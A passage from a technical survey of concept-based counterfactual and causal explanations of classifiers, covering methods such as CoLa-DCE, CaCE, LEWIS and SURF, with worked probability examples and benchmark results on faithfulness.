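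Motzkus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20 channels. They compared it with LDCE, the method it extends, which uses the whole gradient. These are the shares of generated pictures that the classifier put in the target class:

| Classifier | LDCE, target from similar class names | LDCE, target from nearest image | CoLa-DCE, target from nearest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.1% | 95.6% | 82.1% |
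| ResNet18 | 84.6% | 95.7% | 84.6% |
| ViT | 83.3% | 91.7% | 84.7% |

The CoLa-DCE paper describes its method as on a par with LDCE, but this is true only when LDCE uses its original targets. With the same targets, limiting the change to 20 channels lowers the score by 7 to 13.5 percentage points. CoLa-DCE changes fewer concepts, but its images for VGG16 and ResNet18 differ from the originals by about 12% more in total pixel values than LDCE's do, although they are slightly closer on a measure based on the features of a standard network. Twenty concepts is also a lot to look through for one photograph.

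CoLa-DCE lifts the restriction to the listed concepts for the final 50 steps, which has no visible effect on the content of the picture but makes the classifier choose the target more often. In some cases, therefore, changing the listed concepts wasn't enough, and changes that nobody can see were also needed. Keeping the restriction would be more informative, even though the success rate would be lower.

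### What dermatologists saw in the generated images

With any of these generators, somebody has to work out what changed. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, dermatologists did this for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two came from the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were two research models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and SIIM-ISIC, a reconstruction of a competition winner.

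The researchers used two collections of photographs, one taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin, and one taken with ordinary cameras. They trained ten generative models, one for each combination of classifier and collection, to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier rates benign and one it rates malignant. They also trained the models to change only attributes that affect the classifier's output. Comparing the two versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because any flaw the model always introduces will be in both.

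After discarding pairs with visible flaws or the wrong outputs, two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They noted which version looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference in their own words rather than a fixed vocabulary.

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and nearly always appeared in the malignant version, which is consistent with medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. Most of the differences in the surrounding skin had no basis in medical practice. Brown spots, hair, skin texture and a pink tint each affected some classifiers, and the same attribute could make a cancer prediction more likely or less likely depending on the classifier.

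The second most common difference in the ordinary photographs was the surrounding skin, which was consistently darker in the malignant version. This difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting. DeGrave and colleagues argue that either would be worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

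The researchers tested colour separately, because software can make a photograph pinker without changing anything else. They made all 20,260 dermatoscope images pinker and ran the classifiers again. This lowered DeepDerm's malignancy rating and raised Scanoma's, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, but the dermatologists had noticed a pink tint most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs. The frequency of a change is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects the output.

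The colour test is good evidence that the pink tint matters, but the other attributes were not tested this way. Many pairs differed in several ways at once. If a generator always removes hair while lightening the lesion, nobody can tell from the pairs whether removing the hair alone would have mattered. The training was supposed to prevent changes that don't affect the classifier, and the claim that every observed difference matters depends on the training having worked. The results would also miss small patterns that affect a classifier but that dermatologists don't notice.

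Individual counterfactual pairs helped to distinguish reasonable mistakes from strange ones. Scanoma rated one harmless lesion malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would also have biopsied it. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it would have recognised with a lighter lesion, redder skin and less hair, although dermatologists would not expect a lighter lesion to be more suspicious.

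### Choosing among many answers

Researchers usually judge counterfactual changes by three properties. A change is valid if it produces the target output, sparse if it involves few concepts, and plausible if the changed input could exist. (Abid and colleagues call the first of these "correctness" and use "validity" for realistic concept levels, so figures for "validity" in different papers may not measure the same thing.)

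Improving one property often worsens another. In the pickup example, a cap that makes the change more plausible doubles the number of concepts changed. CoLa-DCE's restriction to 20 channels makes its changes sparser but lowers the share that are valid. If only validity mattered, the investigator could replace the photograph with any picture of the target class, which would explain nothing. Plausibility is the hardest property to check. CCE limits each concept separately, so it can still produce implausible combinations, such as realistic amounts of snow and bathtub in the same image. Its limits also don't account for causal side effects, such as the need to remove a person's hair when making them bald.

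Even after an investigator has settled on a balance, many changes may do equally well. If changing any one of ten concepts would reach the target, there are ten one-concept answers, and the one the user sees may depend on the order of the search. Akula and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can have several fault-lines. *CX-ToM* learns from users' responses which rival class to explain against, but this doesn't determine which of several changes to report for that class.

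A valid counterfactual change supports only the claim that it would have been enough to change the model's output. It doesn't show that the change was necessary or that the user has no easier option. When several changes are valid, whoever provides the explanation can also abuse the freedom to choose among them. A bank could always report the change that sounds most respectable, such as a higher income, when a different postcode would have worked just as well. Fixing in advance how changes are scored and which ones are allowed would make this harder, as would reporting several changes that have no concepts in common.

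Which concepts may change should depend on who will use the explanation. A patient can retake a photograph in better light but can't change the colour of their skin, so an explanation for patients should hold skin tone fixed. An explanation for auditors should let it vary, because they are looking for cases where a change in skin tone alters the diagnosis. The target class should also depend on the user. CoLa-DCE chooses the nearest class, which makes success more likely, but a doctor who wants to know why a model ruled out melanoma needs the change that would have led to "melanoma", even if "freckle" is nearer.

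### Models built to answer the question

Some models have counterfactual concept changes built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its output from those predictions alone. Counterfactual concept bottleneck models add a component that takes a target class and returns concept values that would lead to it. The model learns to do this alongside its ordinary predictions. If a user changes "wool" from absent to present, the model computes its output directly from the new value, without relying on a concept vector that might represent something other than wool.

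This makes them a replacement for an opaque model more than an explanation of one. An organisation that already uses an image classifier would have to train a new model, normally with concept labels for its training images, and the explanations would describe the new model. The step from pixels to concepts also remains opaque, so painting wool onto the goat in the image may not have the same effect as changing the value of "wool" inside the model.

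## Concepts that cause one another

If a young woman in a photograph had been old, her hair might have been grey. An investigator who changes "young" to "old" therefore has to decide whether to change her hair too. Search methods such as CCE change it only if that helps to reach the target label. The alternative is to also change the other concepts that her age would have affected, which requires a model of how concepts cause one another.

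### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has a variable for each concept and a function that computes the variable's value from its direct causes. For hair, the function might be $\text{hair} = f(\text{age}, u)$, where $u$ is a background variable for genes, dye and whatever else makes hair differ among people of the same age. The model's causal graph has an arrow from age to hair but doesn't specify $f$.

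An intervention, written do(age = old), sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its own causes. Setting someone's hair to grey therefore doesn't make them older. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, answers a counterfactual query about a particular person in three steps:

1. Use the observations to work out which values of $u$ are possible for this person, and how likely each one is.
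2. Set the age to "old".
3. Recompute the hair, and then the classifier's output, with the same values of $u$.

Suppose a classifier uses only grey hair, labelling people who have it "old" and everyone else "young". Grey hair occurs in 60% of old people and 10% of young people, and nothing influences both age and hair colour. The classifier labels a young woman without grey hair "young". Would it have labelled her "old" if she had been old?

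If the investigator holds her hair fixed, changing her age never alters the output. If age can act on her hair, the answer depends on which of four types of people she belongs to. The two percentages are compatible with both of these extreme cases:

| Type | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Never grey | 40% | 30% |
| Grey only when old | 50% | 60% |
| Grey at any age | 10% | 0% |
| Grey only when young | 0% | 10% |

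She is young and not grey, so she belongs to one of the first two types, which together make up 90% of people in both cases. The probability that she would be grey if she were old is 50/90 in the first case and 60/90 in the second.

This quantity is the probability of sufficiency, which for a cause $x$ and an outcome $y$ is

$$PS = P(y_{do(x=1)} = 1 \mid x = 0,\ y = 0)$$

Let $p_1$ be the share of cases with the outcome when the cause is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. If nothing influences both cause and outcome, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the range

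$$\frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} \ \le\ PS\ \le\ \frac{\min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0}$$

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions. A million more portraits would let us estimate the 60% and the 10% more precisely, but any value from 5/9 to 6/9 would still be possible. Photographs of the same people decades apart would help, because they could show whether anyone is grey only when young. If nobody is, the answer is exactly 5/9. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Here it is an assumption about people's hair, not about the model, and it seems safe for natural hair but less safe for dyed hair.

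Knowing more about the causes of grey hair can also narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) argues for causal knowledge in general. Suppose half the population comes from families in which 100% of old people and 20% of young people are grey, and the other half from families in which 20% of old people and no young people are grey. The overall percentages are still 60% and 10%, but the probability of sufficiency is now exactly 5/9. If we also know which kind of family the woman comes from, the probability is 1 for the first kind and 0.2 for the second.

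### The effect of one concept with the others held fixed

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, hold the other concepts fixed. The causal concept effect is the average change in a classifier's output $f$ when a concept $C$ goes from absent to present:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

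where $I$ is an image produced from its concepts. The definition assumes that it is possible to change one concept and leave all others the same, which Goyal and colleagues admit may fail for concepts that exclude each other. In the grey-hair example, the CaCE of age is 0. If age could act on hair, the average effect would be 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5.

CaCE is meant to separate influence from correlation. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, a method may list "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle", even though removing the cars from the image would not change the output. Goyal and colleagues tested this on images they had made themselves, for which they could compute the true effect. One set had horizontal and vertical bars in red or green, and another had pictures of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. They then estimated the same effects with a variational autoencoder,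 a generative model that can produce either pairs of new images that differ in one concept or a version of an existing image with the concept changed.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Invented pairs | Redrawn images | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
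| Bathrooms and showers | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so the TCAV column is not as bad as it looks. Still, the score of 0.76 in the first row suggests that colour had an effect, when it had none. The column for redrawn images is more worrying, because explaining a particular photograph requires redrawing it, and redrawing recovered only about half the true effect when the correlation was strong.

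On celebrity portraits, where the true effect is unknown, the estimates for blonde hair were close to those from another image generator, StarGAN. This is weaker evidence because two generators can share a fault. CaCE is also an average, so a concept that raises the output for half the images and lowers it equally for the other half scores zero.

### A causal model, a generator and a classifier

Bjøru and colleagues let changes spread from one concept to another. Their framework has three parts:

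1. A structural causal model relates the concepts $z$ to one another.
2. A generator $\alpha$ turns concepts into an input, $x = \alpha(z, w)$. Here $w$ stands for everything the vocabulary doesn't cover, such as the background.
3. The classifier $h$ labels the input. The investigator only needs to be able to query it.

For a local explanation, suppose the investigator changes the concepts $a$ to new values $a'$. Let $d$ be the concepts that $a$ influences and $r$ the rest of the vocabulary. The probability of sufficiency for a new label $y'$ is

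$$P(\hat{y}_{do(a=a')} = y' \mid x) = \sum_{d'} P(d_{do(a=a')} = d' \mid z)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[h(\alpha(a', d', r, w)) = y'\big]$$

The generator produces one picture for each combination $d'$ of the influenced concepts, and the classifier labels each picture. The probability of sufficiency is the total probability of the combinations that get the new label. For a subgroup, such as people without grey hair whom the classifier labels "young", the probability of sufficiency is the average of the local probabilities.

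### Young faces and attractive faces

Bjøru and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They explained two classifiers built on ResNet-50, a standard image network. One classified people as young or not and the other as attractive or not, both with more than 80% accuracy. They used StarGAN as the generator. To draw the causal graph, they used an algorithm to find attributes that depend on each other and a large language model to set the direction of each arrow. They made age and gender independent because they considered the correlation between them an accident of the data.

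They also had to choose the functions. Grey hair depends on age and gender, each with two values, so there are 16 possible functions. The researchers ruled out most of them, including any in which people are grey when young but not when old. The data then determined what share of people each remaining function describes: 77% never go grey, 15% do so when old only if they are men, and 7% do so when old whatever their gender. A young woman without grey hair would therefore have about a 7% chance of having it if she were old, compared with 22% for a young man. The researchers point out that these numbers describe celebrities, not people in general.

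StarGAN generated four older versions of one woman's portrait, with and without grey hair and glasses. The classifier still labelled the version with neither feature as "young", but it labelled the other three as "old". The probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair or glasses if she were older, which was 0.121. Across all functions compatible with the graph and the data, it ranged from 0.121 to 0.138. With hair and glasses held fixed, the probability of sufficiency was 0.

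Across everyone in the test set whom the classifier labelled "young", these were the shares for whom one change was enough to produce "old":

| Change | Share |
|---|---|
| Add grey hair | 31.8% |
| Add glasses | 0.2% |
| Remove makeup | 0.0% |
| Make the person old | 97.2% |

Adding grey hair changed the label for 58% of the men but 18% of the women. The near-zero figures for glasses and makeup suggest that redrawing a face doesn't by itself make the classifier label it "old".

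The causal model made little difference to the effect of age, which was 96.6% with the concepts treated as independent. StarGAN also draws wrinkles and other signs of age, which were evidently enough to change the classifier's output for nearly everyone. The causal model mattered more for attractiveness. Adding makeup to young women the classifier had labelled unattractive changed the label for 35.3% of them when nothing else could change, and for 41.0% when makeup could also affect how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows looked.

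TCAV disagreed with these results about arched eyebrows. For women, adding them had a TCAV score of 0.995, but changed the label to "attractive" for only 3.4%. Part of this gap is expected, because TCAV counts any increase in the model's score for "attractive", even one too small to change the label. However, *removing* arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" for 8.5% of women and 21.4% of men, while according to TCAV, removal nearly always counts against that label. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV vector includes concepts that correlate with arched eyebrows. A fault in the generator could also explain the disagreement.

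When StarGAN added a five o'clock shadow to portraits of young women, the classifier relabeled 13.9% of them "attractive". This is one reason to suspect the generator, which may also have changed something else, such as the skin or the apparent age. Regenerating every portrait with its concepts unchanged would show how much of the effect comes from redrawing alone.

Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge such problems. StarGAN treats age as either young or old, so it may make a person near the boundary look younger when it is only supposed to change their nose. Its pictures of people with grey hair were also worse than the others, which may have contributed to the effect of grey hair. They used the whole original portrait as $w$, although the framework requires $w$ to be independent of the concepts. They also trained the classifier, the generator and parts of the causal model on the same data.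 If two attributes occur together in that data and only one is in the vocabulary, the generator may change both when it is only supposed to change the named one.

The causal model is the hardest part to check. Its graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, which the researchers defend as shorthand for social expectations that the graph omits. Even if the graph is right, the functions relating its concepts remain uncertain. The ranges in this demonstration were narrow, but for rare observations, two models that fit the data equally well can give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

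### Explaining the model or explaining the world

The case for holding hair fixed is that the classifier in the grey-hair example uses no other sign of age. If 90% of old people had grey hair instead of 60%, the probability of sufficiency would rise to between 8/9 and 1, even though the classifier would be the same. The explanation is therefore partly about the population. A developer who reads that "being old" was likely to change the output may also look for parts of the classifier that detect wrinkles, when there are none.

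Bjøru and colleagues argue for letting age act on hair, because the effect of age with all other concepts held fixed depends on which concepts are listed. If "young" is the only concept on the list, changing it also changes the hair and wrinkles. Once grey hair is on the list, holding it fixed removes part of the effect. If the list contains every visible feature, holding them all fixed leaves age with no effect on any image classifier. The total effect is the same in all three cases if the causal model and the generator are right. Readers are also likely to take "if she had been old" to include what usually comes with being old.

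An auditor has another reason to want the total effect. An employer's model that rejects grey-haired applicants disadvantages old people, even if it uses no other sign of age. Saying that age has no effect on its decisions would correctly describe the calculation, but would badly mislead people about who gets hired.

Investigators can report both parts separately. In the example, grey hair is certain to change the output to "old", and the probability that the woman would have had grey hair if she were old is between 5/9 and 6/9. All the uncertainty is in the second statement, which is about the world rather than the model. A single probability hides this, and readers who doubt the assumptions about hair can't replace them. It seems best to give the effect on the model first and add the causal part for readers who want to know what would have happened to a person or a group.

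### When the concepts are already inputs

Many models take a table of features instead of an image, so explaining them requires no generator. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, treat the input features as the concepts. They object to counterfactual explanations that change each feature independently, because such changes may be impossible in the real world. For example, an applicant who wants a higher income may have to change jobs, which resets her years with her employer.

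For a person who was refused a loan, the LEWIS system gives a feature a sufficiency score, which is the probability that a better value would have led to approval. For a person who got a loan, it gives a necessity score, which is the probability that a worse value would have led to refusal. In an example based on German credit data, a refused applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture, and an approved applicant would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse credit history.

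LEWIS needs a causal graph and past decisions, but not the functions. With the right graph, past data are enough to work out what share of all applicants would get a loan if everyone chose to repay over 24 months. They aren't in general enough to work out what share of the *refused* applicants would have got one, for the same reason that the woman's hair remained uncertain. LEWIS therefore bounds the answer to such questions unless further assumptions determine it. Its main restriction is that the features must already mean something to people, which excludes pixels.

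### Learned causal explainers and missing concepts

In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) train a second model to imitate the classifier. This model predicts the concepts in an input and passes them through a causal graph to reproduce the classifier's score. The graph can come from experts or an algorithm. They tested the method on a classifier of bird photographs and on two models that detect fraud in online purchases, and report that it reproduced the scores more closely than other concept-based explainers did.

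That result is hard to interpret for one version of the method, which takes the classifier's score as an input and uses it to set the strength of the arrows. Such a model can match the score even if its explanation is wrong. What Moreira and colleagues call the total effect of a concept is also a problem. They describe changing the concept while keeping the other concepts fixed. In the grey-hair example, this would give age an effect of zero, even with an arrow from age to hair in the graph.

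DiConStruct also requires a vocabulary that contains everything the classifier relies on. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) addresses the case where some concepts are missing. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews adds one point each for good food and good service, and subtracts one for each that is bad. If good food and good service have a correlation of 0.6 and the investigator has labels only for food, a linear regression gives food a weight of 1.6 instead of 1, because that weight includes part of the effect of service.

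MCCE is meant to correct this by building pseudo-concepts from the model's own representation of the text. It makes them uncorrelated with the labelled concepts, so that they add only new information, and then fits a linear model to both sets. But adding uncorrelated variables to an ordinary least-squares regression leaves the existing weights unchanged. In the example, the pseudo-concept can capture only the part of service that food doesn't predict, so food still has a weight of 1.6 even though the linear model now fits the classifier perfectly.

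MCCE nevertheless did well on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time. With two of the four concepts hidden, its average error for a BERT classifier was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a regression without pseudo-concepts. The improvement probably comes from a better prediction for each review, since MCCE estimates an effect by subtracting the classifier's actual output from the linear model's prediction for the changed concepts. Another method, the Causal Proxy Model, had an error of 1.01, but unlike MCCE, it needs edited reviews for training. Gao and Chen tested MCCE only on this data set, whose edits hold the other concepts fixed.

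Causal effects can also be trained into a model instead of estimated afterwards. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, keep a model's encoder and train a new head that can use only concepts. The training penalises any effect from absent concepts and rewards contributions that add up across concepts. Rountree and colleagues claim these effects only for the new head, not for the original model. An additive head also cannot reproduce some simple rules. The AND model for pickups is one example, because no concept in it has an effect on its own.

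## Whether a concept explanation is true of the model

Suppose a company uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to rate job applicants from their personal statements. An explanation method reports that the ratings depend most on education, work experience and age. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tested a case like this by changing concepts and measuring the effects. The largest effects came from work experience, education and race. By that standard, the explanation is plausible, because it matches what people expect, but it isn't faithful to what the model does, because it lists age instead of race.

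An odd explanation can also be true. "The model would have recognised this dog if there had been snow" was correct for the networks that Abid and colleagues had trained on dogs in snow, even though it sounds absurd. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports that grass texture was important to an animal classifier's label "rabbit". This may also be true, but nobody can tell from how sensible it sounds. Tests of faithfulness therefore don't rely on human judgement of the explanation. Some check whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the model's outputs, and others measure how the outputs change when a concept changes.

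### Completeness

Completeness, as Yeh and colleagues define it, is the share of a model's accuracy that concept scores alone can recover. They compute the dot product of each concept vector with the representation of each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, and set low values to zero. A small network $g$ learns to turn these scores, $s(x)$, back into a representation, which goes to the model's own head. With $y$ for the correct label and $a$ for the accuracy of guessing, the completeness of a set of concepts is

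$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\text{head}(g(s(x))) = y\big] - a}{P\big[\text{head}(\text{enc}(x)) = y\big] - a}$$

A completeness of 1 means that the concept scores are enough to match the model's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. Completeness is defined for a set of concepts as a whole. For example, if a model outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, and each is independently present half the time, knowing all but one of them gives a completeness of 0, and adding the last one raises it to 1.

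For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.8% if guessing is right half the time. The concepts were clusters of short phrases: direct criticism ("worst", "awful"), negative wording ("not", "doesn't"), remarks about the plot, and strong praise.

Yeh and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use $g$. They added five phrases from one cluster to the end of every test review. The classifier's average score for a positive review fell from 0.52 to 0.10 with direct criticism and to 0.36 with negative wording, and rose to 0.68 with strong praise. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the output. However, a concept's effect on the output is evidently different from its contribution to completeness. ConceptSHAP, which divides completeness among the concepts as Shapley values, gave negative wording a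 higher score (0.31) than direct criticism (0.28). Yeh and colleagues suspect that negative wording helps to identify mildly negative reviews, which direct criticism would miss.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) that completeness compares the recovered predictions with the correct labels, not with the model's outputs. So if the model is wrong on 10% of reviews and the version based on concepts is wrong on a different 10%, completeness is 1, even though the two disagree on 20% of the reviews.

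They instead define a completeness error, the smallest average difference from the model's outputs that any function of the concept scores can achieve. For methods that can rebuild the representation from the concepts, they prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The fidelity error is the change in the model's outputs when the rebuilt representation replaces the original, and $L$ is the most the head can amplify a change in the representation. The fidelity error is therefore at most $L$ times the rebuilding error, so accurate rebuilding guarantees similar outputs. In tests on an ImageNet classifier, rebuilding the representation just before the final layer gave a fidelity error of about a quarter of this limit.

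Allowing any function makes the standard very weak on a finite set of images. Even a single random direction will almost certainly give every image a different score, so a lookup table could convert each score into the model's exact output. Completeness therefore measures the information in the concept scores, not how the model uses them. If every truck in the data is on a road, a function can recover the label "truck" from the "road" score even if the model's head ignores roads. Kůr and colleagues didn't exploit such lookup tables in their experiments, where functions fitted to the concepts did at most about 9% better than the model's own head.

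### Reproducing the output by a hidden route

A test like this needs a surrogate, a procedure that computes an output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), object that the surrogates in use are too complex. In their own test of the network $g$, the surrogate had about a million learned values. The reader of an explanation never sees these values, so a good result may come from them and not from the concepts. The surrogate also ignores the concepts' importance scores, which could be completely wrong without affecting the result. The test in ICE, a forerunner of CRAFT, has no learned values but also ignores the importance scores.

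Other researchers delete concepts in order of importance and treat a steep drop in accuracy as a sign that the explanation is faithful. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests because nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and because the result may be unlike anything in the training data. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features from explanation tools. When concepts are redundant, a correct explanation can also look unfaithful until all of the redundant concepts are deleted.

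Their alternative, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), uses a calculation that a reader could in principle do. For each class $i$, it multiplies the amount of each concept in the input, $p_{i,k}(x)$, by the concept's importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(x)$$

SURF compares these sums with the model's raw scores for all classes. It also converts both into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives "pickup" 80% and "ship" 20%, and the surrogate gives each 50%, the probability error is 0.3.

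To compare the tests themselves, Kumar and Ahuja applied them to explanations whose quality they knew. They started with a classifier for the 101 classes of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The "perfect" explanation consisted of the final layer's own weights, split into one direction and one importance score per class. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the directions too. These are the probability errors:

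| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Random importance scores | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Random directions and importance scores | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

ICE's test didn't detect the random importance scores, and ConceptSHAP's test gave the completely random explanation the best score. The second result is probably unfair to ConceptSHAP. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the surrogate received one class's concept at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues use one set of concepts for all classes. The surrogate's training also started with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for that algorithm. The training may have failed, since a network of this size should do better with perfect concepts. The objection to ignoring importance scores still holds.

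### How faithful are discovered concepts?

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven methods that discover concepts without labels, with five concepts per class. These are the results for the Caltech-101 classifier:

| Method | Error in raw scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.38 | 99.7% |
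| MCD | 2.60 | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.93 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For MCD and HU-MCD, they left out the remainder that the concepts don't explain, because a reader can't interpret it. On a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.7 years on average. The model itself misses people's true ages by 5.1 years.

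The probability errors exaggerate the problem for some methods. CRAFT's surrogate usually picks the same class as the model, yet its error is as high as that of a random explanation. An error of 0.88 results if the model gives one class a probability of about 89% and the surrogate gives all 101 classes nearly equal probabilities. The surrogate's probabilities are nearly equal when its raw scores are too small, even if those scores are in the right order. Neither ICE's nor CRAFT's importance scores are meant to be used as multipliers. ICE uses TCAV scores, and CRAFT bases its scores on how much each concept contributes to variation in the output.

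CRAFT's result on celebrity portraits may have a similar cause. Its surrogate predicted only 19.6% of yes-or-no attributes correctly, far worse than guessing. CRAFT's concept amounts can't be negative, and importance scores based on variation shouldn't be either, so apart from a constant, SURF's sum can never lower an attribute's score. A surrogate that nearly always predicts "yes" would be wrong most of the time, because most people lack most of the attributes.

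Rescaling the importance scores before the comparison would help to separate wrong units from wrong concepts, but some methods would still do poorly. Rank correlation, which ignores scale, was only 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and about 0.15 for MCD and HU-MCD, compared with 0.13 for the right directions with random importance scores. Most of these ranks concern classes that the model has effectively ruled out, so they matter more for "why not a ship?" than for "why a pickup?". Kumar and Ahuja partly blame the fact that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class.

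Using more concepts didn't reliably make explanations more faithful. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although a deletion test had favoured HU-MCD.

SURF applies only to the final layer, where an explanation can score perfectly and still be useless to a reader. The explanation with a perfect score gives one concept per class, which amounts to "pickup, because it points in the pickup direction". SURF is also computed from the concept vectors without their names, so relabelling "wheels" as "clouds" would leave every score unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing SURF with a study of whether people understand the concepts. For named concepts, someone also needs to check that each vector represents the concept it is named after, because it often doesn't.

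### Comparing scores with measured effects

A test on edited inputs depends on what the concept's name means, because someone has to change that concept in the input. Abraham and colleagues published CEBaB, a collection of edited restaurant reviews, in 2022 for such tests. A good explanation should estimate the reference effect, which is the difference between a model's outputs for the original and the edited review. Toker and colleagues consider the reviews too short and simple, and think human rewriting only approximates a real intervention. LIBERTy instead generates both the original and the changed text from a structural causal model with known functions.

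One of its three datasets consists of interviews with nurses. In a published example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. The department comes from

$$\text{department} = \text{round}(0.5 \times \text{gender} + 0.4 \times \text{race} + 0.4 + \text{noise})$$

with results below 0 or above 3 set to the nearest allowed value. The nurse is African American, which the dataset codes as 0, and men are coded as 1. With noise of 0.7, the formula gives 1.6 for a man, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. For a woman with the same noise it gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o then writes each interview from the concept values, a template and some details about the person. Both versions use the same template and details, and GPT-4o runs without randomness, so the two interviews differ only because of the changed concept and whatever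 it causes.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Text pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | Experience of workplace violence: none, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Medical forum posts | The writer's disease | 932 |
| Personal statements | The applicant's quality, from weak to outstanding | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five language models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the data, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight explanation methods, five of which work by matching. For example, to estimate the effect of being female on the prediction for a male nurse, these methods find the three most similar interviews with female nurses and compare the model's outputs. A sixth method has the language model Gemini edit the original text. A seventh erases the concept with LEACE, which they used only for symptoms because a symptom,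 unlike age, can be absent. The eighth, ConceptSHAP, provides only global scores.

Error distance measures how far an explanation is from the reference effect, with 0 as the ideal. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly indicates which of two concept changes raises a class's probability more. Random ordering would score about 0.5. These are the results for individual texts:

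| Method | Error | Order | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
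| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (forum posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The best method judges similarity with an encoder trained on the same prediction task. That encoder is a DeBERTa model, which probably explains much of the method's success on DeBERTa. On GPT-4o, it leads the next best method by only 0.04. Matching also did best at ranking concepts over a whole dataset. ConceptSHAP's published top-three lists, one for nurse interviews and one for forum posts, each contain only one of the three most influential concepts.

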